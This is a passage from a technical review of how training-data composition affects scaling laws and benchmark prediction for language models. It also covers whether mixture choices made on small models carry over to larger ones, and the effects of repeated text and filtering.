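The formulas in the previous section predict loss, and researchers fitted most of them to models trained for the purpose. In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) tried to predict the benchmark results of 52 models that other teams had published. They added data composition to the Chinchilla formula, alongside model size and token count. Their main claim is that the mixture affects how quickly a model improves with more data, as well as how good it is at any given point.

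### A data exponent that depends on the mixture

They start with a separate Chinchilla formula for each benchmark:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The data term B/D^β treats all tokens alike. If u_k is the share of domain k, then u_k D is the number of tokens from that domain. Because the shares sum to one, log D can be split into one part for each domain and a remainder:

log D = Σ u_k log(u_k D) + H(u), where H(u) = −Σ u_k log u_k

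The logarithm of the data term is log B − β log D, so every domain's part has the same multiplier, β. Hamidieh and colleagues give each domain its own multiplier, β + γ_k:

log of the data term = log B − Σ (β + γ_k) u_k log(u_k D) − β H(u)

If the mixture stays the same while D grows, the data term now falls with this exponent:

β + u₁γ₁ + u₂γ₂ + … + u_Kγ_K

A domain with a positive γ makes the loss on that benchmark fall faster as training data grows, in proportion to the domain's share. Hamidieh and colleagues call this synergy, and they call a negative γ interference. Under interference, the loss still falls, but more slowly than β alone would imply. If every γ is zero, the formula reduces to Chinchilla's.

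#### Code and the HumanEval exponent

Results on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, motivate the formula. The models were trained on Dolma 1.7, an earlier relative of Olmo 3's corpus, or on versions of it that lack certain sources. A single exponent of 0.28 for all the mixtures explained only 17 per cent of the variation in loss, while separate exponents for each mixture fitted almost perfectly. The exponent was 0.45 for the full mixture and 0.18 for the mixture without code.

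| Exponent | Data term left after ten times more data | Data needed to halve the data term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (full mixture) | 35% | 4.7 times as much |
| 0.28 (one exponent for all mixtures) | 52% | 12 times as much |
| 0.18 (without code) | 66% | 47 times as much |

A developer who assumed an exponent of 0.28 would underestimate the benefit of more data for the first corpus and overestimate it for the second. As expected, a model trained without code learns to predict code slowly, but Chinchilla's formula cannot represent this effect.

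The two exponents are less certain than the near-perfect fit suggests. Larger models usually train on more tokens, so the same improvement can be attributed to size or to data. Across the 52 models, Hamidieh and colleagues found that β could vary tenfold with almost no change in the quality of the fit. Each mixture also had only a few models. The ordering is more certain, since models trained with code and mathematics had a lower loss on HumanEval at every size.

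### Pairs of domains as extra tokens

A second version of the formula adds an effect for two domains that occur together. It replaces D with an effective number of tokens:

log D_eff = log D + Σ (γ_k + γ_l) σ_kl s_kl, summed over all pairs of domains k and l

Here s_kl is roughly the smaller of log(1 + u_k D) and log(1 + u_l D), so it is zero if either domain is missing. The coefficient σ_kl is specific to each pair of domains and is the same for every benchmark, while the γs differ between benchmarks. A positive product has an effect like that of extra tokens. The largest values of σ were 2.55 for code with science and 2.40 for code with mathematics, and the clearest negative value was for mathematics with books.

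The bonus can't be taken literally as a number of tokens. With σ at 2.40 and the two γs adding up to only 0.1, the formula treats the corpus as 48 times its actual size when the scarcer domain has 10 million tokens, and 144 times when it has 1 billion. Most of the bonus comes from the first few million tokens, so the term mostly indicates whether both domains are present.

A positive σ reduces the effective tokens on any benchmark where the two domains' γs add up to a negative number. The coefficient amplifies the effect the two domains already have, and does not measure whether combining them helps.

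Hamidieh and colleagues ruled out one simple explanation, that σ just measures how similar two domains are. They compared the text embeddings of sample documents. Code and mathematics had a similarity of 0.31, while web pages and books were more similar, at 0.50, but showed no synergy.

### The models and the scores

The 52 models have between 70 million and 20 billion parameters. Thirty come from DataDecide, a project that trained small models on different corpora. Thirteen belong to the Pythia and GPT-Neo families, which were trained on the Pile, and the other nine are OLMo, OpenLLaMA and RedPajama models. Hamidieh and colleagues assigned every data source to one of eight domains: books, code, encyclopedias, legal text, mathematics, questions and answers, science and web pages.

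They used 11 benchmarks. Five require the model to write an answer: HumanEval and MBPP (programming), GSM8K, TriviaQA, and IFEval (following precise instructions). Most of the small models fail such tests completely, and 55 per cent of the 52 solve no HumanEval problem, so for these five the researchers measured bits per byte on the reference answer. The other six are ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, RACE (reading), LAMBADA (guessing a passage's last word), and two tests of predicting ordinary text, one from Wikipedia and one from C4.

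To put all these measures on one scale, they ranked the models on each benchmark and replaced each rank with the matching point on a bell curve. This prevents a few extreme scores from dominating the fit, but it discards how far apart the scores were. If the three best models scored 0.50, 0.51 and 0.80 bits per byte, a common version of this transform would turn the gap of 0.01 into 0.44 and the gap of 0.29 into 0.23. The fitted law therefore predicts how a model would rank among these 52. It can't predict the loss of a much larger model, which is what developers usually want from a scaling law.

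The next table gives the coefficients γ for three benchmarks. They apply to the transformed scores, so they are not comparable with the exponents of 0.45 and 0.18.

| Domain | HumanEval | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.34 | +0.67 | +0.31 |
| Code | +0.47 | +0.19 | +0.88 |
| Questions and answers | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.14 |
| Science | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.22 |
| Web pages | −0.45 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
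| Encyclopedias | −0.69 | +0.24 | −0.10 |
| Books | −0.90 | −0.67 | −0.32 |

According to these figures, mathematics helps a model write Python almost three times as much as code does. This may be partly because Algebraic Stack, a collection of source code for mathematical work, is labelled as mathematics. Mathematics also never made up more than a few per cent of any model's corpus. At a share of 2 per cent, a coefficient of 1.34 adds only 0.03 to the exponent, so mathematics can have a visible effect in the fit only if its coefficient is large.

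### Accuracy on models left out of the fit

Hamidieh and colleagues fitted each formula to four fifths of the models and predicted the results of the rest, repeating this until every model had been held out. They report R², the share of the variation in results that the predictions explain. A value of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average.

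Accounting for data composition raised R² the most on the programming tests. Chinchilla's formula had an R² of 0.41 on HumanEval and 0.20 on MBPP, while the formula with a separate γ for each domain had 0.92 and 0.88.

They also refitted several earlier laws to the same models. Some of these laws leave out model size and token count because their designers kept both fixed, so the researchers added the missing terms.

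| Formula | Median R² over the benchmarks | Mean | Worst benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains and pairs | 0.912 | 0.903 | 0.866 |
| Domains only | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.874 |
| Exponential law, with size and tokens added | 0.910 | 0.871 | 0.554 |
| Additive law | 0.847 | 0.791 | 0.395 |
| RegMix, with size and tokens added | 0.790 | 0.747 | 0.511 |

The pair terms raise the median by 0.006 but lower both the mean and the worst result. They may describe something real, but they hardly improve predictions. The exponential law of Ye and colleagues, once it includes model size and token count, has a slightly higher median than the formula with domains only, but it fails badly on at least one benchmark. The comparison is good evidence that a scaling law for benchmarks should include composition, but much weaker evidence that composition belongs in the exponent, since a law that puts it elsewhere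 does about as well on a typical benchmark.

The test is also easier than the real task, which is to predict how models will perform when trained on a corpus nobody has tried. When a DataDecide model is left out, the fit usually still includes models of other sizes trained on the same mixture, so the formula only has to interpolate between them. Leaving out a whole model family or a whole mixture would be closer to the real task. The researchers also made the test easier by dropping benchmarks on which Chinchilla's formula did worse than predicting the average.

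### Few mixtures behind many models

The 52 models use only about ten distinct mixtures, and two combinations of domain shares account for 95 per cent of the variation between these mixtures. The first is mostly the share of code. In the second, books, science and legal text rise and fall together. Mixtures that vary in so few ways can't determine eight separate coefficients, so the fit relies on a penalty that pushes most coefficients towards zero.

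The second combination is a particular problem because it largely separates the Pile from the other corpora. The Pile is about 27 per cent science and 15 per cent books, while the others are 69 to 97 per cent web pages. Models trained on the Pile are also older and differ in many details of training. If they perform worse for any of these reasons, the fit may wrongly attribute this to books and science text. This could explain why science text has a coefficient of −0.54 on ARC-Challenge, although the test is a science exam.

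The coefficients for code have better support because DataDecide includes models trained on the same corpus with and without code, which rules out most other explanations. Hamidieh and colleagues still describe all their coefficients as associations that do not establish cause.

Refitting the formula to the 28 models with at least 1 billion parameters did not change the sign of any of the 13 largest reliable coefficients, though the one for science on ARC-Challenge shrank to −0.18. The synergy between web pages and question-and-answer text was about the same in the DataDecide models alone (2.52) as in the full set (2.39). These checks show that the estimates do not depend on a few unusual models, but they don't make up for the lack of variety in the mixtures.

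### Mixtures chosen by the formula

A better test is to train new models on mixtures that the formula predicts will be good or bad. Hamidieh and colleagues did this with 30-million-parameter models trained on 3 billion tokens and 150-million-parameter models trained on 5 billion. Each predicted mixture gave two domains together about 90 per cent of the tokens and the other five 2 per cent each. The baseline gave all seven domains equal shares. The "shift" column shows the result of applying the coefficients above to each mixture, and the last two columns show bits per byte on the reference answers, where lower is better.

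| Test | Mixture | Shift in the exponent | 30M | 150M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Predicted best: 50% mathematics, 40% code | +0.81 | 1.110 | 0.721 |
| | Equal shares | −0.04 | 1.268 | 0.868 |
| | Predicted worst: 50% books, 40% encyclopedias | −0.70 | 1.503 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K | Predicted best: 50% mathematics, 40% encyclopedias | +0.41 | 1.779 | 1.402 |
| | Equal shares | +0.02 | 1.818 | 1.643 |
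| | Predicted worst: 50% books, 40% web pages | −0.41 | 1.935 | 1.591 |
| IFEval | Predicted best: 50% code, 40% mathematics | +0.55 | 1.513 | 1.324 |
| | Equal shares | +0.09 | 1.451 | 1.366 |
| | Predicted worst: 50% books, 40% science | −0.23 | 1.551 | 1.365 |

The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst one in all six comparisons, and Hamidieh and colleagues take this as confirmation of the formula. But the formula also implies that equal shares should come in between, which happened in only three of the six. On IFEval, the smaller model did better with equal shares than with its predicted best mixture, and the larger model's results with equal shares and the predicted worst mixture were almost identical. On GSM8K, the larger model did better with the predicted worst mixture than with equal shares.

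The HumanEval result is large and consistent, but it is easy to guess without a scaling law that a model trained mostly on code and mathematics will predict Python better than one trained on books and encyclopedias. The choice of encyclopedias for GSM8K is a less obvious prediction. The mixture containing them did well, but the experiment didn't include a mixture with something else in their place, so the mathematics may explain the whole result.

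The formula also lacks the diminishing returns of the laws in the previous section, in which each further increase in a domain's share helps less than the one before. The benefit of a domain with a positive γ instead grows slightly faster than its share, so the best mixture is always the most extreme one allowed. If nothing limited the shares, the best mixture under the formula for HumanEval, a test of programming, would be all mathematics and no code. The limits of 2 and about 50 per cent came from the researchers and from the amount of text available. The coefficients of Hamidieh and colleagues are therefore more useful for choosing which domains to try than for setting their shares.

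### When the corpus changes, so does the meaning of a loss

Predicting loss is useful only if lower loss goes with better abilities. Hamidieh and colleagues checked this for the five tests on which they used bits per byte as the loss. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.72 for IFEval, −0.69 for TriviaQA, −0.62 for GSM8K, −0.54 for HumanEval and −0.39 for MBPP. Lower loss therefore tended to go with higher scores on all five, but the correlation was weakest for the two programming tests, where composition improved the predictions most. The correlations are weaker partly because many models score exactly zero, so differences in loss among them don't correspond to differences in score.

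Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied how the loss on general text relates to the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints, they found that the two usually follow a shifted power law:

L_test = K (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

E_text and E_test are the lowest losses a model trained on a given corpus could reach on each kind of text. K and κ set the shape of the curve.

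They then changed one part of the training at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had little or no effect, and the tokenizer had a minor one. Even replacing a Llama transformer with Mamba, which has a very different design, barely moved the curve. Switching the corpus between C4, FineWeb-Edu (a collection of educational web pages) and a version of the Pile moved it a lot. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted it slightly.

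In an invented example, K and κ are 1 and E_text is 2.0 for both corpora, but E_test is 1.5 for corpus A and 1.8 for corpus B. A model trained on A with a general-text loss of 2.5 has a test loss of 2.0, while a model trained on B with a general-text loss of 2.3 has a test loss of 2.1. Choosing the corpus by general-text loss would therefore favor B, even though the model trained on A has the lower test loss.

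Two models trained on the same corpus to the same loss should do about equally well on the tests, as Du and colleagues also found with models of three sizes. Loss is not a reliable guide to test performance when researchers compare different mixtures, which is what mixing laws are for. Researchers can avoid this problem by predicting the loss on benchmark answers directly, as Hamidieh and colleagues did. However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues swapped entire corpora, so their results don't show how far the curve moves when a developer changes the share of code by a few percentage points.

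Their curves also describe loss rather than test scores. The Mamba models never scored above chance on ARC-Challenge, yet the formula fit their loss on its correct answers as well as it did on easier tests.

### Benchmarks that do not follow the loss

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, studied how task scores change with loss. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study whose models followed a simple law on average. Only 18 of the tasks (39 per cent) improved smoothly enough for the law to fit. On the other 28, scores jumped suddenly, got worse as the loss fell, went up and down, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

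The 39 per cent figure comes from one set of models, so it should not be read as a general success rate. Some tasks may show no trend only because the models cover too narrow a range. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no visible trend in one study and a clearer one in another whose models varied more. CommonsenseQA showed the opposite pattern, with a clean curve in the study whose models varied less. That study also used a different number of answer options, and such details are evidently enough to change a scaling law.

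Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that the choice of text for measuring loss can decide which corpus looks better. They used CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, to compare models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama. They matched the models first by their loss on web text like C4's, and then by their loss on code in 100 programming languages.

| Test | Models matched by loss on web text | Models matched by loss on code |
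|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | No difference | C4 looks much better |
| CoQA | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

This is probably because RedPajama contains a lot of code and C4 very little. When a C4 model and a RedPajama model are compared at the same loss on code, the C4 model has had far more training, which has also made it better at English. A general law can't fix this by fitting the numbers more closely, because the problem is what the loss measures.

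*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers can still use loss to compare architectures, because models trained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss. A score may jump or stay flat as the loss falls, but it does so at the same point for every model trained on that corpus, even when nobody can predict the score at a loss no model has reached. In the paper's own test, two transformer designs followed a single trend on an easy science benchmark. The paper makes an exception for changes in the data, which break the link between loss and ability.

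### Perplexity as a measure of the strongest models

In November 2026, this question became part of a debate about how to limit the pace of AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He describes pretraining as the source of most of the intelligence that other methods harness. He published OpenAI's own measurements as a first step.

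These measurements illustrate the difficulty with changing data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes them as covering 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on text from OpenAI's codebase that the models had not seen. The loss (the logarithm of perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A real improvement in pretraining would produce such a change, but so might a larger share of code in the corpus, or code more like OpenAI's. If the data changed in either of these ways, the models may not have improved as much at other things. Measuring loss on several kinds of text would help separate these explanations.

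In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raises a different objection. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but says it does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives an example from the published data. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability.

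According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, at only 137. Kaplan also warns that a developer could change its training methods so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.

Kaplan's objection weakens research on data mixtures less than it weakens the proposed limit. Most mixture experiments compare base models before any reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can't distort the comparison. But developers can't use these experiments to predict which base model will gain most from the later stages of training. In the experiment by Akter and colleagues, two pretraining mixtures produced the same average score, but one was 4.3 points ahead after fine-tuning. A scaling law fitted to the base models' average scores would have shown no difference between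 the two mixtures.

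## Whether findings from small models hold for larger ones

Developers use experiments on small models to choose data for larger models that are too expensive to train more than once, so they need to know which results hold for the larger models.

### Rankings, best mixtures and scores

Small runs might predict how several candidate data mixtures will rank for a larger model, which of all possible mixtures will be best, or what score the model will get. In the following invented example, a developer trains models with 10 million and 100 million parameters on mixtures with three shares of code, then extends the trend in a straight line to 1 billion parameters.

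| Share of code | Score, 10M | Score, 100M | Predicted score, 1B | Actual score, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 34 | 38 | 55 |
| 30% | 31 | 36 | 41 | 57 |
| 50% | 29 | 32 | 35 | 45 |

The three mixtures rank in the same order at every size, which is enough for a developer who has to pick one of them. However, the predicted scores are 10 to 17 points too low. The best share of code, estimated from the peak of a parabola through the three scores, also shifts slightly, from 27 per cent for the 100-million-parameter models to 23 per cent for the largest ones.

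A forecast that is accurate to within one point can still rank two mixtures in the wrong order if they differ by only half a point.

### Choosing between two corpora

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often results from small models correctly predict which of two corpora will produce the better large model. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora, with 100 tokens per parameter. The corpora include well-known web collections with different quality filters, blends of two corpora, and Dolma 1.7 with and without its code. For each of the 300 pairs, they checked whether the corpus that gave the better small model also gave the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

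Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better of two corpora about 80 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Each small model used about 2 per cent of the compute of a full-size run. Some mistakes are unavoidable because the large models' results also vary by chance. For some corpora, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 points on most tasks.

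They also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several sizes. The standard one predicts the loss L from the training compute C, then the accuracy from the loss:

L = A/C^α + E

accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

All the letters except L and C are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each corpus. For the same compute, none of the eight methods picked the better corpus more often than a simple ranking at one size. This is surprising, because the fitted trends crossed frequently, and a ranking at one size cannot predict that one corpus will overtake another. Errors in the fitted curves probably outweighed the benefit of predicting a crossing. The result does not count against the mixing laws, because they use the domain shares to pool information from many mixtures, which none of the eight methods did.

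How well small models predicted the better corpus varied greatly by benchmark. They could do so for ARC-Easy with 0.001 per cent of the compute of a full-size run, but SocialIQA was hard to predict at every size. Predictions often improved when they were based on the probability the small models gave to the correct answer instead of on their accuracy. With this measure, small models using 0.01 per cent of the compute predicted the better corpus correctly more than 80 per cent of the time on MMLU, HellaSwag and two programming tests.

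Judging the small models by the probability they gave to the correct answer did not help with GSM8K or a second mathematics test, where predictions of the large models' accuracy were still little better than guessing. More than 80 per cent of predictions were correct only when the researchers judged the large models by that probability too. The large models, with 1 billion parameters, probably solve so few of these problems that their accuracy is mostly noise. Small experiments are therefore least informative about the kind of reasoning that much of the research on code and mathematics is meant to explain.

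*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test while choosing the data for Olmo 3. It divided web text into 24 topics, trained small models and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures, and compared their average bits per byte on the correct answers to 52 tests. The rank correlation with the 1-billion-parameter models was 0.73 for models with 1 million parameters and above 0.89 for those with 15 million or more. If the results follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that the small models put about 77 per cent of pairs of mixtures in the same order as the large ones, and 0.90 means about 86 per cent. RegMix's 1-million-parameter models had reached 0.97, but on the easier task of predicting the loss on web pages.

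### Training settings that change the ranking

Comparing datasets by training small models on them can give the wrong ranking even for models of that size, if the training settings suit one dataset better than another. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a filtered web corpus called DCLM with a version that has stricter limits on repetitive text. They trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on each corpus at each of two similar learning rates. DCLM did better at the lower rate and worse at the higher one, both in loss and in average accuracy on five benchmarks.

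A single training step shows how this can happen. With learning rate η, the loss on the test text changes by approximately:

−η (g′ · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

Let g be the gradient on the training text, g′ the gradient on the test text, and H the Hessian of the test loss. Suppose g′ · g is 1.0 for dataset A and 0.8 for dataset B, while gᵀHg is 4 for A and 1 for B. At a learning rate of 0.05, a step on A lowers the test loss by 0.045 and a step on B by 0.039. At 0.2, B lowers it more than A, by 0.14 compared with 0.12, because the gᵀHg term grows with the square of the learning rate.

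Developers usually tune the settings of their final model to its data, so they want the dataset that gives the best results after tuning. Tuning a small model for every candidate dataset would take many runs. Wang, Wu and colleagues instead propose training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which brings the curvature term close to zero.

The test covered 23 datasets, with the large models tuned separately for each. When the large model was a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, the rank correlation between its ordering of the datasets and that of each of three types of small model was below 0.75 at the small models' usual learning rates and above 0.92 at the lower ones. At the usual rates, a developer who trained large models on only the few top-ranked datasets could end up with a loss more than 0.25 higher than with the best dataset.

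This is good evidence that the method works for loss on ordinary text. But a model with such a low learning rate learns very little, and the researchers explain that its ranking mainly reflects how closely the training text resembles the test text. The method would probably miss data that helps only after a model has learned other skills, or domains that a model does not learn until they exceed a certain share of the corpus. DataDecide used the same settings for every corpus at a given model size, so its 80 per cent may not apply to large models whose settings are tuned to their data.

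### Evidence that the best mixture moves

Kang, Sun and colleagues (*AutoScale*, 2024) showed that the best mixture can change with the length of training, even when model size is fixed. They searched for good mixtures of RedPajama's domains for the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, once with 300 million training tokens and once with 1.2 billion. Each mixture beat the other at the training length it was chosen for. Wikipedia and scientific papers helped most in short runs, while ordinary web pages continued to lower the loss in longer ones.

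To explain this, they assume that each domain i adds its own term to the loss:

β₁N₁^(−γ₁) + β₂N₂^(−γ₂) + …

N_i is the number of tokens from the domain, β_i is a constant, and γ_i determines how quickly the domain's benefit shrinks as tokens are added. When the tokens are divided in the best way, one more token from any domain would lower the loss by the same amount. In this invented example, γ is 1 for domain A and 0.5 for domain B, and the constants are chosen so that equal shares are best for a run of 100 million tokens.

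| Total tokens | Tokens from A | Tokens from B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 50 million | 50 million | 50% |
| 1.2 billion | 400 million | 800 million | 33% |
| 16 billion | 3.2 billion | 12.8 billion | 20% |

From each row to the next, A's tokens increase 8-fold and B's 16-fold. The best mixtures at two lengths therefore determine the best mixture at any greater length. Kang and colleagues used this rule to extrapolate mixtures that lowered GPT-2's perplexity at least 28 per cent faster than the others they tested. However, 1.2 billion tokens is only 1.6 tokens per parameter for this model, far below the Chinchilla formula's 20. They observed this change very early in training, and a similar increase in length might matter less later on.

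The main evidence on model size comes from the capacity-aware law of Li and colleagues. The law predicts that, as the model grows, the best mixture for a balanced set of benchmarks contains more text from their knowledge domain and less mathematics and code. They suggest that larger models absorb general knowledge more efficiently. They calculated the shift in the mixture from the fitted law and did not confirm it with a separate search at each size.

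They compared several mixtures in their 55-billion-parameter model. The table gives weighted average scores in per cent for four objectives, each with its own mixture.

| How they chose the mixture | Balanced | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, after trying many on the large model | 49.6 | – | – | – |
| Best for small models | 51.4 | 44.8 | 49.7 | 55.1 |
| Exponential law | 51.9 | 47.9 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
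| Shukor and colleagues' laws | 52.6 | 49.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Capacity-aware law | 53.2 | 49.7 | 52.8 | 56.5 |

On the balanced objective, reusing the small models' mixture did 1.8 points worse than using the mixture from the capacity-aware law. On mathematics it did 4.9 points worse, so a developer with a specialized target has more reason to account for model size. But the mixtures also came from different fitting methods, so size may explain only part of these gaps.

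### Good mixtures that still work in larger models

The same table shows that a mixture can help a larger model without being the best one for it. The small models' mixture beat the hand-designed one by 1.8 points, although most of that lead came from one test, HumanEval.

Because loss changes slowly near the best mixture, a developer can use a small model to avoid bad mixtures even if the best share of a data source differs by several percentage points for a larger model.

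In *MergeMix*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) chose a data mixture using one model and used it to train another with twice as many parameters. They trained four copies of a partly trained 8-billion-parameter model, each on 5 billion tokens of one type: mathematics, code, instructions with responses, or web and other text. They then averaged the copies' parameters in different proportions and tested the resulting models. Over a short stretch of training, the parameter changes from different kinds of text roughly add up, so an average of the copies behaves much like a model trained on data mixed in the same proportions. For 12 mixtures, the ranking from this method had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from real mid-training runs.

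The 8-billion-parameter model scored an average of 58.4 with the chosen mixture, compared with 57.9 with a mixture that a company's data team had tuned by hand. The chosen mixture also outperformed the hand-tuned one in the 16-billion-parameter model.

This result is consistent with the capacity-aware law. Both are mixture-of-experts models that activate 1.4 billion parameters per token, and Li and colleagues plot their shift against active parameters. By that measure, the models are the same size. Wang, Tian and colleagues also did not search for a data mixture on the larger model, so their result shows that the mixture was good there but not that it was the best.

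The Olmix experiments cover a larger difference in model size. Chen, Murray and colleagues chose mixtures using 30-million-parameter models, and these improved a 1-billion-parameter model's results by about 12 per cent over a mixture that used text in proportion to the amount available. The best of these mixtures matched the proportional mixture's final result in a third of the training steps. In Dai and Zheng's tests, mixtures predicted for models with three to eight times more parameters beat the mixtures that were best for the small models, which suggests that adjusting the mixture for model size can improve results further.

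But testing more data mixtures on a small model doesn't always find a better one for a large model. Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, chose mixtures for a 12-billion-parameter model by testing candidates on a 70-million-parameter model. As they tested more candidates, the best candidate's score on the small model rose, but its score on the large model went up and down. Beyond some point, the search was probably selecting mixtures that suited peculiarities of the small model.

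The order in which the small model needed different data transferred better to the large model. Choi and colleagues trained the small model on five kinds of short artificial story until it reached a target on each, always giving the most text to the skills furthest from their targets. When they repeated that sequence with the large model, it needed 39 per cent fewer training tokens than when each kind of story got an equal share. In a similar test with MMLU subjects, a fixed mixture with the same overall shares as the sequence kept only a tenth of the savings. Both tests used narrow skills with fixed targets, so the result may not extend to pretraining on a whole corpus.

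### Repeated text in longer runs

Small and large runs also differ in how often they repeat scarce text. If a domain of 100 million tokens makes up 10 per cent of the training mixture, a run of 500 million tokens uses only half of the domain, while a run of 8 billion tokens goes through it eight times.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens. With more repetition, the value of each extra pass falls. The researchers replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of tokens:

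D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant of about 15. For a domain with 1 billion tokens, the formula gives:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| 4 | 4 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 16 | 16 billion | 10.5 billion |
| 64 | 64 billion | 15.8 billion |

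The domain is never worth more than 16 billion new tokens, however long the training lasts. The formula overestimates the benefit of extreme repetition because it can't represent a loss that eventually rises, as happened in some runs with 44 passes.

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, tested how much this distorts the choice of a mixture. They mixed web pages with WikiText, a 117-million-token set of good Wikipedia articles, and looked for the mixture that gave the lowest loss on unseen WikiText. They kept the model size fixed and tried to predict the best mixture for a long training run from runs one sixteenth as long.

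One set of short runs used all of WikiText, and another used only a sixteenth of it so that the text would repeat as often as in the long training run. The table gives the error in the predicted share of web pages, in percentage points.

| Parameters | Short runs with all of WikiText | Short runs with matched repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 25 | 55 |
| 124 million | 65 | 20 |
| 345 million | 75 | 10 |
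| 757 million | 75 | 5 |
| 1.17 billion | 85 | 10 |

Without matched repetition, predictions from the short runs included far too much WikiText. An error of 85 points is enough to turn a mixture of mostly web pages into one of mostly WikiText. Matching repetition corrected most of this error, except in the smallest model, where it made the prediction worse.

Extrapolating from ordinary runs of two different lengths also reduced the error for the largest model, to 9 points, but each mixture then used 19 per cent of the long run's tokens instead of about 6 per cent. Using four lengths reduced the error to 1.4 points but used 94 per cent of those tokens.

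Most earlier methods for choosing a data mixture don't limit how often the mixture repeats a domain. Chen, Murray and colleagues reviewed six, including RegMix, AutoScale and the exponential law, and found no such limit in any of them. When they added limits for Olmo 3, the recommended mixture changed considerably. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* reports that larger models extract more from limited data, so a small model's results may not hold for a larger one even if both make the same number of passes over the data.

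### Filters that lose in long runs

Filtering creates the same problem because it shrinks the corpus. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. The strictest filter, which produces the DCLM corpus, kept 2.1 per cent of the sample, or about 14 million tokens. They trained models of several sizes, some for hundreds of passes, and measured the average loss on three cleaner collections of text.

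The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on it than on any filtered version. A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of doing better on the unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions. A developer who tested filters only on a very small model would therefore reach the wrong conclusion about a large model trained for long enough on the same limited text.

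Capacity seems to matter as well as repetition. Mohri and colleagues added documents with shuffled words to the sample. These documents harmed the smallest model, but in most amounts they improved the 330-million-parameter model after about 11 billion training tokens. The larger model could apparently learn which words occur together without becoming worse at ordinary sentences.

The amount of training needed grows faster than the corpus. This table compares unfiltered text with the 13 per cent of it that the RefinedWeb filter keeps, for a 1-billion-parameter model.

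| Unfiltered text available | Passes before unfiltered text wins | Approximate training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion | 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion | 10 | 100 billion |

Larger models need fewer passes. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate over both model size and corpus size, and estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their version of Common Crawl would beat training on RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ operations. That is 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs, about 5 × 10²⁶. The extrapolation extends a trend from 10 billion tokens to a corpus 24,000 times larger, so it could be far off.

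Mohri and colleagues note that Goyal and colleagues had already concluded in 2024, from models that connect images with text, that developers with more compute should filter less strictly. But neither result is a reason to stop filtering now. The full DCLM corpus has 3.8 trillion tokens, so a run as long as Olmo 3's would go through it less than twice, and the experiments with repeated text suggest that this much repetition does almost no harm.
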